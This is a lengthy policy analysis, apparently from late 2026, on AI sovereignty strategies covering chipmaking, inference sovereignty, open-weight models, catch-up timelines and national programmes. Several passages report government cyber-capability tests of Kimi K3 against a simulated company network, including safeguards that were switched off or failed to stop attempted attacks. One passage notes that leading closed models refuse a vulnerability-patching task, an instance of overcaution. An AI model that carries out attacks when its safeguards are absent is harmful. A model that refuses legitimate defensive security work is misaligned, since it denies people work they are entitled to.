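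The short construction time is a more awkward problem, because supporters of investing in chips value what rivals cannot copy quickly, and if Europe can open a plant in two years, so can others. Miller answers that customers find it hard to leave. Once a carmaker or an arms manufacturer has tested and certified a component, changing the supplier means repeating the tests and taking on new liabilities. This protects suppliers in cars and defence, but the protection is less obvious for AI chips, since a packaging plant would stand idle without advanced processors, which would still come from Taiwan.

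Miller also wants Europe to do some advanced manufacturing, but his two papers propose different facilities. *The Fab is Not Enough* proposes one complex for 2nm chips and below by 2035, as part of a programme costing €80–120 billion, so specialising in this way would be hardly cheaper than the Commission's plans. *The Next Silicon Decade* rejects subsidies for a large 2nm fab and proposes a small public foundry to make prototypes below 5nm. European designers would test their chips there, then send them to a partner such as TSMC for volume production. But designers work from a particular manufacturer's data kit, so moving to TSMC would probably mean redoing much of the design. The foundry would preserve skills, but it could supply few chips if imports stopped.

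The papers also differ on older chips. The first warns that subsidised Chinese factories will undercut European ones at mature nodes. The second makes fabs for 12nm to 90nm chips the first pillar of its strategy, because European industry depends on them. Both can be right, but then governments must keep paying for these fabs as insurance, and the fabs will give Europe little bargaining power.

Lithography fits the argument far better than packaging or older chips. ASML took decades to gain its monopoly on EUV machines. Miller wants the EU to help pay for High-NA EUV, a newer version that prints finer patterns, and to decide on exports jointly. In return for access to the machines, other countries would guarantee European customers a share of their advanced chips.

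A wider group of middle powers could pool its efforts in the same way. Germany has Zeiss, a leader in chipmaking optics, and Japan has the equipment maker Tokyo Electron. Joint funding would spread the cost of the next generation of machines among more governments. A shared export policy would also make it harder for the United States to pressure one government at a time, as it did when it pressed the Dutch to restrict ASML's sales to China.

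The Netherlands would have to agree to share control of ASML, its most valuable industrial asset, but it recently reasserted its national authority over export licences for some of the company's machines. Its partners would also be paying to strengthen a company that already leads its field, so they would need a firm promise of chips or machines in return. The coalition would not have sole control over who can buy the machines, because ASML is still bound by American export rules.

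## The case for secure access and wide use instead of either

Few countries have a company like ASML to protect, and even fewer could help raise $500 billion for a frontier developer. The third camp's argument is about the remaining countries. People in this camp argue that a frontier training capability costs too much to keep, because each model soon has to be replaced by a more expensive one. They also argue that advanced chipmaking takes too long to build, because the leaders will have moved on by the time a newcomer reaches today's standard. They would rather countries spent the money on domestic data centres that run existing models, stored copies of open-weight models, skilled staff, wider use of AI, and agreements that secure access to foreign systems.

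Many policy researchers hold some version of this view. *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls for "managed interdependence", and Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* prefers the term "AI agency", meaning a country's ability to make choices in its own interest. Researchers who share this aim disagree about how much dependence is safe, and their proposals range in cost from under a billion dollars to several hundred billion.

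### Controlling where a model runs

The cheapest detailed plan is in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), which two University of Surrey researchers wrote in August, two months after the US government's action against Fable 5 cut off users around the world. They distinguish control over how models are trained from control over where they run. Only a country that can train frontier models can produce a better one when it needs to. But a country that controls where a model runs has the trained parameters on its own machines and under its own law, so no foreign government can switch the model off, and sensitive data can stay in the country.

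Woodward and Rogoyski use the term "inference sovereignty", where inference means running a trained model. They cite analysts who think that most of the economic value of AI, and nearly all the legal exposure, comes from running models, although most of the money that governments announce goes towards training them. They consider frontier training out of reach for a state that starts with little, and recommend a portfolio of four cheaper investments.

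| Investment | Risk it reduces | Indicative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic data centres that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | A foreign government withdraws a model | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Control over data, with legal powers to audit AI systems | Foreigners see sensitive data | Modest, mostly legal and administrative |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and priority fields | The world market neglects local needs | Under $10 million per model |
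| Independent testing of models, and training for staff | The state cannot judge or use what it buys | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

Suppose a government spent $300 million on data centres, $9 million on each of five national models, and $90 million a year on testing and staff. Over four years it would pay about $700 million. Leicht's project would cost roughly 700 times as much, and a €30 billion fab about 50 times as much. These are order-of-magnitude estimates for a small state, and a larger one would need to spend more. Britain has committed £2 billion to public computing power alone. The $700 million excludes subscriptions to frontier models and the cost of getting ministries and companies to use AI.

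Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend that important organisations have at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments, which at the frontier means one American and one Chinese. These organisations should also keep an open-weight model in reserve and regularly practise switching to it. They could then keep working, though less well, if a government withdrew a frontier model without notice. Woodward and Rogoyski think a country with a small budget should not let even these measures displace ordinary computer security. They expect a pound spent on patching systems and managing passwords to buy more protection today than a pound spent on training a model.

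### How much dependence is safe?

The Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, also advises governments to build data centres for running models and leave frontier training to others. But its report, *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), puts more emphasis on wide use. In the foreword, Blair calls failure to get and apply the best systems one of the greatest threats to sovereignty. The report recommends that governments pool their purchases, publish forecasts of the computing power they will need, and open up national datasets in fields such as health and farming. These measures would make a country a more attractive customer, and neighbouring countries could get still better terms by negotiating together.

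Song and colleagues recommend that countries secure access through multi-year contracts with the frontier labs that guarantee a minimum amount of computing power, stable prices and uninterrupted service. They published this advice in January 2026, but the events of June showed that a company cannot keep a promise of uninterrupted service if its own government orders it to stop. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to negotiate with governments, and to ask for published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, and remedies.

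Such an agreement would be with the right party, but a government can break its word too. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves give the example of satellite navigation, where the United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis and Europe, despite decades of alliance, paid for its own system, Galileo. An agreement can make a sudden withdrawal less likely and give a country time to prepare, but the country would still need the fallback.

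Song and colleagues are fairly relaxed about dependence, which they call "not inherently negative". What matters to them is whether a country negotiates a share in developing the technology or simply takes what a supplier offers. (They thank experts from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for guidance, and those companies would be among the sellers.)

The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty*, first published in *Foreign Policy*, argues that control over AI development is an illusion. It compares a government that wants to own every layer to a cook who forges his own pans instead of buying them from the best makers and working on the food. It predicts that by the time a country has copied ASML's machines or TSMC's processes, both firms will be several generations ahead. It recommends that countries instead become indispensable in one narrow field, as the Netherlands has with ASML.

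This is close to Miller's argument for specialising, so the article supports the second camp almost as much as the third. Its examples also vary in strength. Rapidus had no volume orders in July. Falcon in the United Arab Emirates and SEA-LION in Singapore are families of language models designed for particular regions. They may be very useful at home, but foreign companies could keep working without them, so they provide little bargaining power. Even ASML, the best example, is open to dispute, since Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML’s Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn’t Give Europe Strategic Control* questions whether Europe can act as one power on export controls. On this advice, a country with no such speciality would buy from the best suppliers and depend on their willingness to keep selling.

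Brookings takes dependence much more seriously. Its September article warns that data will accumulate in foreign systems, workers will learn one company's tools, and governments will then hesitate to disrupt services that people rely on. At that point a country may be unable to refuse new terms, which is how dependence becomes "subordination".

The article proposes "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers would share what needs scale, including major training runs, computing power, testing and some datasets. Each country and company would then build its own applications on top. The group would concentrate on regulated and industrial uses such as hospitals, electricity grids, railways and telecommunications. Buyers there care who controls a system and which country's law applies, so a Japanese or European supplier might win even at a higher price. Such a supplier would probably lose on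 price alone, since China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial-robot installations in 2024.

Governments would support these suppliers by committing part of their purchasing to them in advance. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. One per cent of that would be €20 billion, twice the public funding on offer for the EU's AI gigafactories. The suppliers could borrow against such orders, much as Airbus did against its launch orders. The money is already in public budgets, but taxpayers would pay the difference if the preferred supplier charged more.

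Brookings estimates that the whole effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and acknowledges that existing European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. The total is hundreds of times the cost of the Surrey portfolio and not far from Leicht's budget, although it would also pay for energy, chips and the conversion of factories. Woodward and Rogoyski also favour pooling, but mainly so that small states can afford to run models. A treasury that rejected frontier training as too expensive would take on much of the same expense if it adopted the Brookings plan.

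### Open-weight models as insurance

The cheap version of the strategy relies on open-weight models, which the developer cannot take back once a country has downloaded them. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that the country must keep its copy on its own storage, because a foreign website or hosting service can cut off access as suddenly as a frontier lab can.

A stored model falls behind as other models improve, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe an older model as "a floor, not parity". The lag matters most in cyber defence, as it does for a fast follower. Even there, sorting through logs and deciding which flaws to fix first do not require a frontier model, but keeping up with a skilled attacker may. In July 2026 British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in web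 browsers. It never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws.

The country can replace its copy whenever a better one comes out, so the problem becomes serious only if the releases stop. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that a determined state can always build last year's model, because better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $1.1 billion, Abecassis and colleagues' estimate for 2026, would still cost about $390 million a year later. Better chips would reduce that figure, though failed experiments would add to it. One such model could use more than half of the four-year portfolio, and a state that had trained only enough staff to run models would struggle to build it.

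The releases could stop, because many of the leading open-weight models come from China and Beijing has begun to assert control over them. In July, officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The same month, Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in one speech. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

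On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Foreigners could still use Chinese models freely through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Models already released would also be exempt. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proposed thresholds for large models include more than 2 trillion parameters, more than 10²⁶ training operations, or a place in the global top ten. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a successor of the same size would presumably fall under the controls. A country that wants insurance needs models it can download and keep, but new ones may need a licence, and China can switch off the exempt services at any time.

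So far Beijing seems willing to grant those licences. It has promised a simpler procedure for open-source releases, and an account linked to Chinese state television said within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had obtained permission. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so. Because it could, countries have good reason to store the current models now and to avoid plans that need new ones every year.

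Washington could interfere with the supply as well. In July it was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Washington might extend such rules to its allies. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American technology. A draft State Department letter described by Brookings says that members of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, may not also join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. Nobody outside the department knows whether it will send the letter. But a government that follows the Surrey advice might have to give up its Chinese supplier in return for guaranteed American access.

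A coalition could escape both governments' control by building the shared model that Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose, but its members would then have to pay for training.

### The chips needed to run a stored model

Large models also need a lot of hardware. In *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI describes its model as the first open one to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. The company recommends running it on 64 or more linked AI chips to serve many users efficiently, but it will run on far fewer. AMD (2026) loaded it onto a single server with eight of its newest chips, which together have enough memory for the model's 1.56 terabytes of data. AMD then tested the model on 1,319 maths problems but made no claims about speed. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes a working installation on two servers with older Nvidia chips.

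One installation is cheap for a government. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran the model on 32 Nvidia chips that together rent for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. Woodward and Rogoyski put the price of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3–5 billion, or $30,000–50,000 per chip. At that price, the recommended 64 chips would cost $2–3 million, and $100 million would buy 30 to 50 such groups. Later models may be larger, but the hardware for a few copies should remain well within the portfolio's budget.

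The number of people who need the model at once is a more serious constraint. The portfolio covers only government and critical infrastructure. If a country also follows the Blair Institute's advice and spreads AI through its banks, factories and shops, most of that use will run on foreign systems, and a withdrawal of access will do more damage than before. Song and colleagues would reduce the danger by requiring suppliers to use open interfaces and let customers move their data and models elsewhere. They also suggest running routine tasks on small local models and saving the frontier systems for difficult ones.

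Those rules make switching possible, but the country still needs enough chips to switch to. It may be unable to buy them in a crisis, because the advanced chips in domestic data centres remain largely under American control, as CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out. A government that promotes wide use should therefore buy spare computing power in advance and add to it as use grows. The portfolio's low hundreds of millions would pay for only the start of that reserve.

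## How quickly new developers have reached the frontier

xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI all began in 2023, and each has since trained a model close to the best in the world. They took between 18 and 40 months. The table compares them, using Epoch AI's estimates of the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The scores come from the October 2026 version of an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), on which the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had 58.

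| | xAI | DeepSeek | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | March 2023 | July 2023 | March 2023 |
| First model | Grok 1, November 2023 | DeepSeek Coder, November 2023 | The model behind the Kimi chatbot, October 2023 |
| First model near the frontier | Grok 3, February 2025 | R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
| Months from founding to that model | 23 | 18 | 40 |
| Operations in a training run | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 4 × 10²⁴ (R1) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ (Kimi K2.5) |
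| Score in October 2026 | 50 or less | 32 | 46 |

xAI's score is an upper limit. Artificial Analysis put a Google model sixth at 50, behind five from Anthropic and OpenAI, so no Grok model it tested can have scored higher.

Whether a model is "near the frontier" is a matter of judgement. Grok 3 beat the models then available to the public on several tests, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the speed unprecedented. But Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* points out that xAI showed results for only four language tests, and that OpenAI had already announced better results for its unreleased o3. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that R1 came 130 days after the first closed model of the same level. Kimi K3 entered the ranking in third place, three points behind the leader, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier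 launches in eight days* (2026).

When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, 32 months after the company was founded, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time. Moonshot took another eight months to get near the world's best models.

The 18-month figure for DeepSeek leaves out earlier work at High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund it grew out of, which had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips in 2021. DeepSeek took more than three years if we count from then. All three companies also succeeded, whereas Mistral, which started in France a month after xAI, has not reached the frontier. A treasury should therefore treat 18 to 40 months as the time it takes when things go well.

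### What they had at the start

xAI had Musk's money and researchers who had already done this work elsewhere. It raised $12 billion during 2024 and had its first large data centre, Colossus 1, running within 122 days, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026).

DeepSeek could draw on the profits of the fund High-Flyer and on chips the fund had bought before the United States restricted their sale to China. It hired mainly young researchers from Chinese universities. Its junior researchers earn about $100,000–200,000 a year, compared with around $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

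Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had done research at Google and Meta, and Alibaba led a funding round of about $1 billion for the company in February 2024. Moonshot could also learn from DeepSeek, which publishes its methods. The architecture of Moonshot's Kimi K2 is similar to that of DeepSeek's V3.

Newcomers can reproduce even methods that the leaders keep secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained the model, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Epoch AI gives a similar example from biology, in which a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. Once one developer has shown that a method works, others can invest in it with much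 less risk.

New developers can also train on the leaders' outputs. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation, using millions of exchanges with American models, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. xAI, an American developer, reportedly spent months training its coding models on outputs from Anthropic's Claude. After Anthropic cut off its access, xAI's engineers continued through personal accounts and a reseller until at least May 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026). A publicly owned developer could hardly use a competitor's outputs in this way.

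Epoch AI thinks distillation could reduce a tenfold disadvantage in computing power several times over, but probably not remove it. Many Chinese developers are roughly that far behind the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The best evidence for distillation's effect comes from Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed others of its size with a sixth of the training data, though distillation was only part of how it was trained.

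The data for distillation are easy to collect. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have taken 100 billion from Claude. But distillation works less well as the copy gets smaller. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics contest. When DeepSeek distilled it into smaller models, the copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. A developer also has to let its model learn by trial and error, which requires practice environments and computing power of its own.

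### Two ways to measure a gap

The usual measure is the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A government deciding whether to fund a developer may care more about the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes the two in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The two gaps are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate.

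Figures in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) show how measures of the lag between developers can differ. Mozilla measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, in hours of human work. The best closed models, which users can reach only through their developers' services, manage tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models do. Task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they were at the open models' present level 4.4 months ago. It doubles every 3.9 months for open models, so they would need 3.1 months to reach the closed models' present level. Closed models would keep improving in that time, so if both rates continued, the open models would catch up in about eleven months.

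scaling01 finds the opposite pattern on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests and gives more weight to difficult ones. Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, looking backward. Looking forward, scaling01 predicted that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected users in April 2026, about 8.6 months after that release. For Chinese developers as a group, the trend gave 11 months. The forward gap was longer because American models were improving faster on this index.

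The forecast for Moonshot now looks slightly pessimistic. scaling01 rates Mythos Preview about level with Anthropic's later Claude Fable 5, and Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores higher than Fable 5 on the index that Raschka uses. Moonshot published the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, just under seven months after Mythos Preview. This isn't a proper test of the forecast because it uses a different index, but seven months is also much longer than the two months between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the first closed model at its level.

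### Why the 2026 estimates differ

Most estimates of the lag in 2026 fall between one and eight months. Epoch AI and Raschka compare general ability. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compare only hacking ability.

| Models | What the estimate measures | Months behind |
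|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (scaling01) | Artificial Analysis' index, mostly practical tasks | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | General ability when the weights came out | 2 |
| Kimi K3 (Raschka) | General ability when the weights came out | 3 |
| Leading open-weight models (Epoch AI) | General ability, average for 2026 | 4 |
| Open-weight models (Mozilla) | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Kimi K3 (scaling01) | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4–5.3 |
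| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (UK AISI) | Hacking | 4–7 |
| GLM-5.3 (Barry) | Hacking | 6–7 |

Epoch AI also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. That average includes earlier years, when the gap was as wide as 14 months, and leaves out American open-weight models, so it is compatible with the four-month average for open-weight models in 2026.

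Much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of tests. Developers can practise more easily on tasks like those in a public test than on tasks they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. In October Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60% of it relies on private questions or answers. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12.

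Secrecy may not explain all of that change, because the new index also uses different tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score on one of them, a set of tasks in a computer terminal. On scientific research tasks it scores 34%, against 63% for the top model. An average of such results is a poor guide to whether a model would be good enough for a particular job.

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 illustrates how a model's distance from the frontier can vary by task. In July the model came first in a comparison of web-page design, ahead of Fable 5. It was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on hard mathematics. It was far behind the leaders in hacking, where it failed to take control of a browser in any of 41 attempts.

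The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a second exercise, an attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so six and seven times.

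The network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. The institutes had also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The test therefore shows a large difference in ability, but a smaller one in what an ordinary user could get each model to do.

The Decoder connects the weak hacking results to the accusations of distillation. This is plausible, since a model trained on a rival's answers would learn little about subjects the rival refuses to help with. But Moonshot may have spent less effort on hacking than on coding. Either explanation is discouraging for a country that wants a national model mainly for cyber defence, because a model that looks two months behind on a general ranking could be much further behind on that task.

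### The arithmetic of catching up

If better methods keep halving the computing needed for a given result every eight months, the same result will take an eighth as much computing in two years. But leading developers keep spending more. If the cost of a frontier training run grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, it will rise almost sixfold in that time.

Matching an existing model gets cheaper over time, but training a frontier model gets more expensive. Suppose a frontier training run costs $1 billion today. In two years, a follower could match its result for $125 million, even if chips got no cheaper. By then, a frontier run would cost $5.8 billion, about 46 times what the follower would spend.

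By the same calculation, each year of delay divides the follower's cost, as a share of the leader's, by about 6.8 (2.4 × 2^1.5).

| Follower's lag | Cost of its run, as a share of the leader's current run |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 62% |
| 6 months | 38% |
| 1 year | 15% |
| 2 years | 2% |

A follower saves a great deal by lagging a year or two, but not by staying a few months behind. This supports Leicht's view that a developer doing its own research four months behind would spend almost as much as a frontier lab. At these rates, its training run would cost a little over half as much as the frontier lab's.

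These rates are uncertain estimates from 2024. Woodward and Rogoyski give a range of 2 to 3.5 for the annual growth in costs, which would put the one-year follower's share between 10% and 18%.

Newer figures for individual models suggest that a developer's skill matters more than the trend. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of the computing that OpenAI used for o1. The eight-month trend would have cut the computing needed by only about 30% in the 130 days between their releases. Epoch AI also estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about one eighty-sixth of the computing used for Grok 4, released in July 2025. The two models score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

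The figures for o1 and Grok 4 are little more than guesses, and distillation may have helped both Chinese developers. Epoch AI also thinks xAI used its computing inefficiently. But even if the estimates are several times too high or too low, a good team can do far better than the average rate of progress. DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, used only about 5% more computing than the May 2025 version of R1 and scored 146 on the same index, up from 142.

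All of these comparisons leave out experiments, which use most of the computing power even at companies that copy other developers, such as MiniMax and Zhipu.

### Whether newcomers stay at the frontier

OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a new model every 51 days on average since late 2025, compared with every 213 days in the years before reasoning models, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). To stay at the frontier, a newcomer must keep producing better models at roughly the recent rate.

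xAI could not do so at first. By May 2026 eight of its co-founders had left, and its pre-training team had shrunk from over 20 people to fewer than five in a year. It had replaced the head of its coding project at least four times within months, and someone had deleted important training data by mistake. xAI had merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February, as Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, notes.

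Colossus 1 also disappointed SpaceX, which wanted to train Grok there and at two other sites at once. The other sites were more than 10 miles away, and the connections were too slow. Colossus 1 also contained several generations of chips, and in a joint training run the faster chips have to wait for the slowest. SpaceX therefore rented the site to Anthropic, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). If xAI mixed generations because it took whatever chips it could get, building the site so quickly was partly to blame.

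The company then recovered, releasing Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.6 in August. That month, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) scored Grok 4.6 at 61 points, level with OpenAI's best model and two points behind Anthropic's. Grok 4.3 had scored 23 points less. But by late October, no Grok model was among the top six.

A developer with enough chips can apparently return to the frontier even after losing much of its team, though staying there is harder. By November, SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Musk warned that renting might be more profitable than developing new AI.

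A coalition whose model failed could still recover some of its investment by renting out its chips and data centres, the largest item in Leicht's budget. Google, for example, has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips. However, such prices depend on a shortage, and the income would fall as the chips aged.

The rental contracts are less reassuring for a government that plans to rent computing power. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is worth up to $84.5 billion, but Anthropic can end it with three months' notice, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Musk says SpaceX can also end it early, and might need the computing power back if it becomes very scarce. Leicht's project would begin on rented chips, so it would need a contract that the provider could not cancel.

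DeepSeek has slipped further than xAI. In April 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the leading American systems, twice R1's lag in early 2025. In October the best DeepSeek model in Artificial Analysis' index was 26 points behind the leader. Moonshot has narrowed its lag, from 95 days with Kimi K3 to 64 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Raschka calculates that the 64-day lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December, because a follower falls further behind every day until it releases a new model.

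The group of leaders has also changed quickly. In early June, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above 50 on Artificial Analysis' index. Six weeks later, six developers did, including xAI, Moonshot and Meta. By October, Anthropic and OpenAI again held the top five places, though the index had been revised.

### Whether AI agents will make catching up harder

Leading labs now use AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, to speed up their research. Epoch AI expects this to favour the labs with the most computing power, because they can run more copies of the best models. Their lead could grow even if their share of the world's chips did not. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the effect was noticeable at most, but likely to become important within a few years.

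If agents were already making it much harder to catch up, the gaps should have widened in 2026, but the evidence is mixed. Epoch AI now puts the average gap for open-weight models at four months, up from its earlier estimate of three. In hacking, UK AISI found that the gap had narrowed to between four and seven months, from between six and ten through most of 2025.

Cloutier and colleagues find that open-weight models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. These models took 8.5 months to match o1, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the first model of the agentic era. But they took six months to match GPT-5.2, which is stronger on the same tests. The trend rests on only three eras, and whether the catch-up time halved in the latest one depends on which model is chosen as its start.

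Comparisons of public models could also miss the effect, since a lab can use a model for research before selling it. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and Moonshot didn't publish weights for a similarly capable model until November, more than eight months later. Delays between training and release are not new, though. OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training, a longer gap than the roughly 114 days between the probable end of Mythos Preview's training and Anthropic's release of Fable 5.

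Followers can also use agents. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is about as good as Fable 5 at writing the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, so Moonshot can use it to speed up experiments. The leaders would still have the advantage of unreleased models and enough chips to run many agents and test their ideas. A new national developer could buy access to good agents but would need a great deal of computing power to make full use of them.

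## How far national programmes have got

No developer outside the United States and China has trained a frontier model. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, publishes the Sovereign AI Index, which tracks government-backed projects in other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the April 2026 edition as finding that all fifty of the top-ranked models came from the United States and China. The August update, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, gives the share as "virtually all".

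The finding is based on a public leaderboard that lists each version of a model separately, so a few companies can fill many of the fifty places. CNAS also classifies models by the nationality of the company, and it counts Google DeepMind's models as American even though the company has its headquarters in London.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts one government-backed AI project in January 2023 and 184, in 67 countries, by mid-2026. Twenty-one of the projects train a model from scratch, and CNAS judges that all of these models lag far behind the frontier. About two thirds of the models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

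### Mistral has come closest

Mistral began in April 2023, a month after xAI, and its founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. xAI released a model near the frontier after 23 months. After 42 months, in October 2026, Mistral announced its most capable model so far, the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4. It ranks in independent tests as the best model from outside the United States and China, but behind open models from four Chinese developers, according to *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026).

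The preview version of Mistral Large 4 scored 38 points on Artificial Analysis' index, 20 fewer than Claude Opus 5.5. When Artificial Analysis switched to mostly private tests later that month, Large 4 fell to 25 while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026). The 13-point drop was typical of open models, twelve of which lost between 12 and 16 points.

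Mistral trained the model for three more weeks and released the weights on 29 October (Maier, 2026, *Le Chonk on the Scales*). The new version completes 41% of a set of terminal tasks, up from 28%. Mistral also reports that in a blind comparison, graders preferred Large 4's code to Kimi K3's 64% of the time and to Opus 5.5's 22% of the time. These results put Mistral level with the best open models at coding, but still well behind the best closed one.

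Large 4 also does well in cyber defence, where governments have most reason to worry about a lag. Mistral reports that it scores 82% on a test of reproducing and patching real vulnerabilities, the highest of any model. But Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on that test because they refuse the task. Large 4's willingness to help is valuable to a security team, but its score is poor evidence that it is more capable than those two models. On a broader index of finding and fixing flaws, Large 4 scores 51%, ahead of Kimi K3's 41% but behind models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

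Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Training took about two months (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*), or roughly 5.5 million GPU-hours. xAI's cluster of early 2025 could have supplied that many GPU-hours in little more than a day, but it would have needed a few days to do the same amount of computing because its chips were slower than Mistral's.

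By a rough estimate, training took 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming the chips averaged a third of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, a plausible rate for a large run. That is a thirtieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, but nearly three times its estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

### Five other countries

The other programmes differ so much that a single ranking of them would mean little.

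| Country | Start | Money | Computing power | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France (Mistral) | April 2023 | €3 billion raised in September 2026 | 3,800 Blackwell chips for training | Mistral Large 4, October 2026 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2023, with Falcon | About $148 billion for AI at home and abroad since early 2024 | Over 4,000 Blackwell chips in Abu Dhabi's government cloud | K2-Think, September 2025 |
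| South Korea | 2025 | Not disclosed | Up to 1,536 H200 chips for training | A.X K1, December 2025 |
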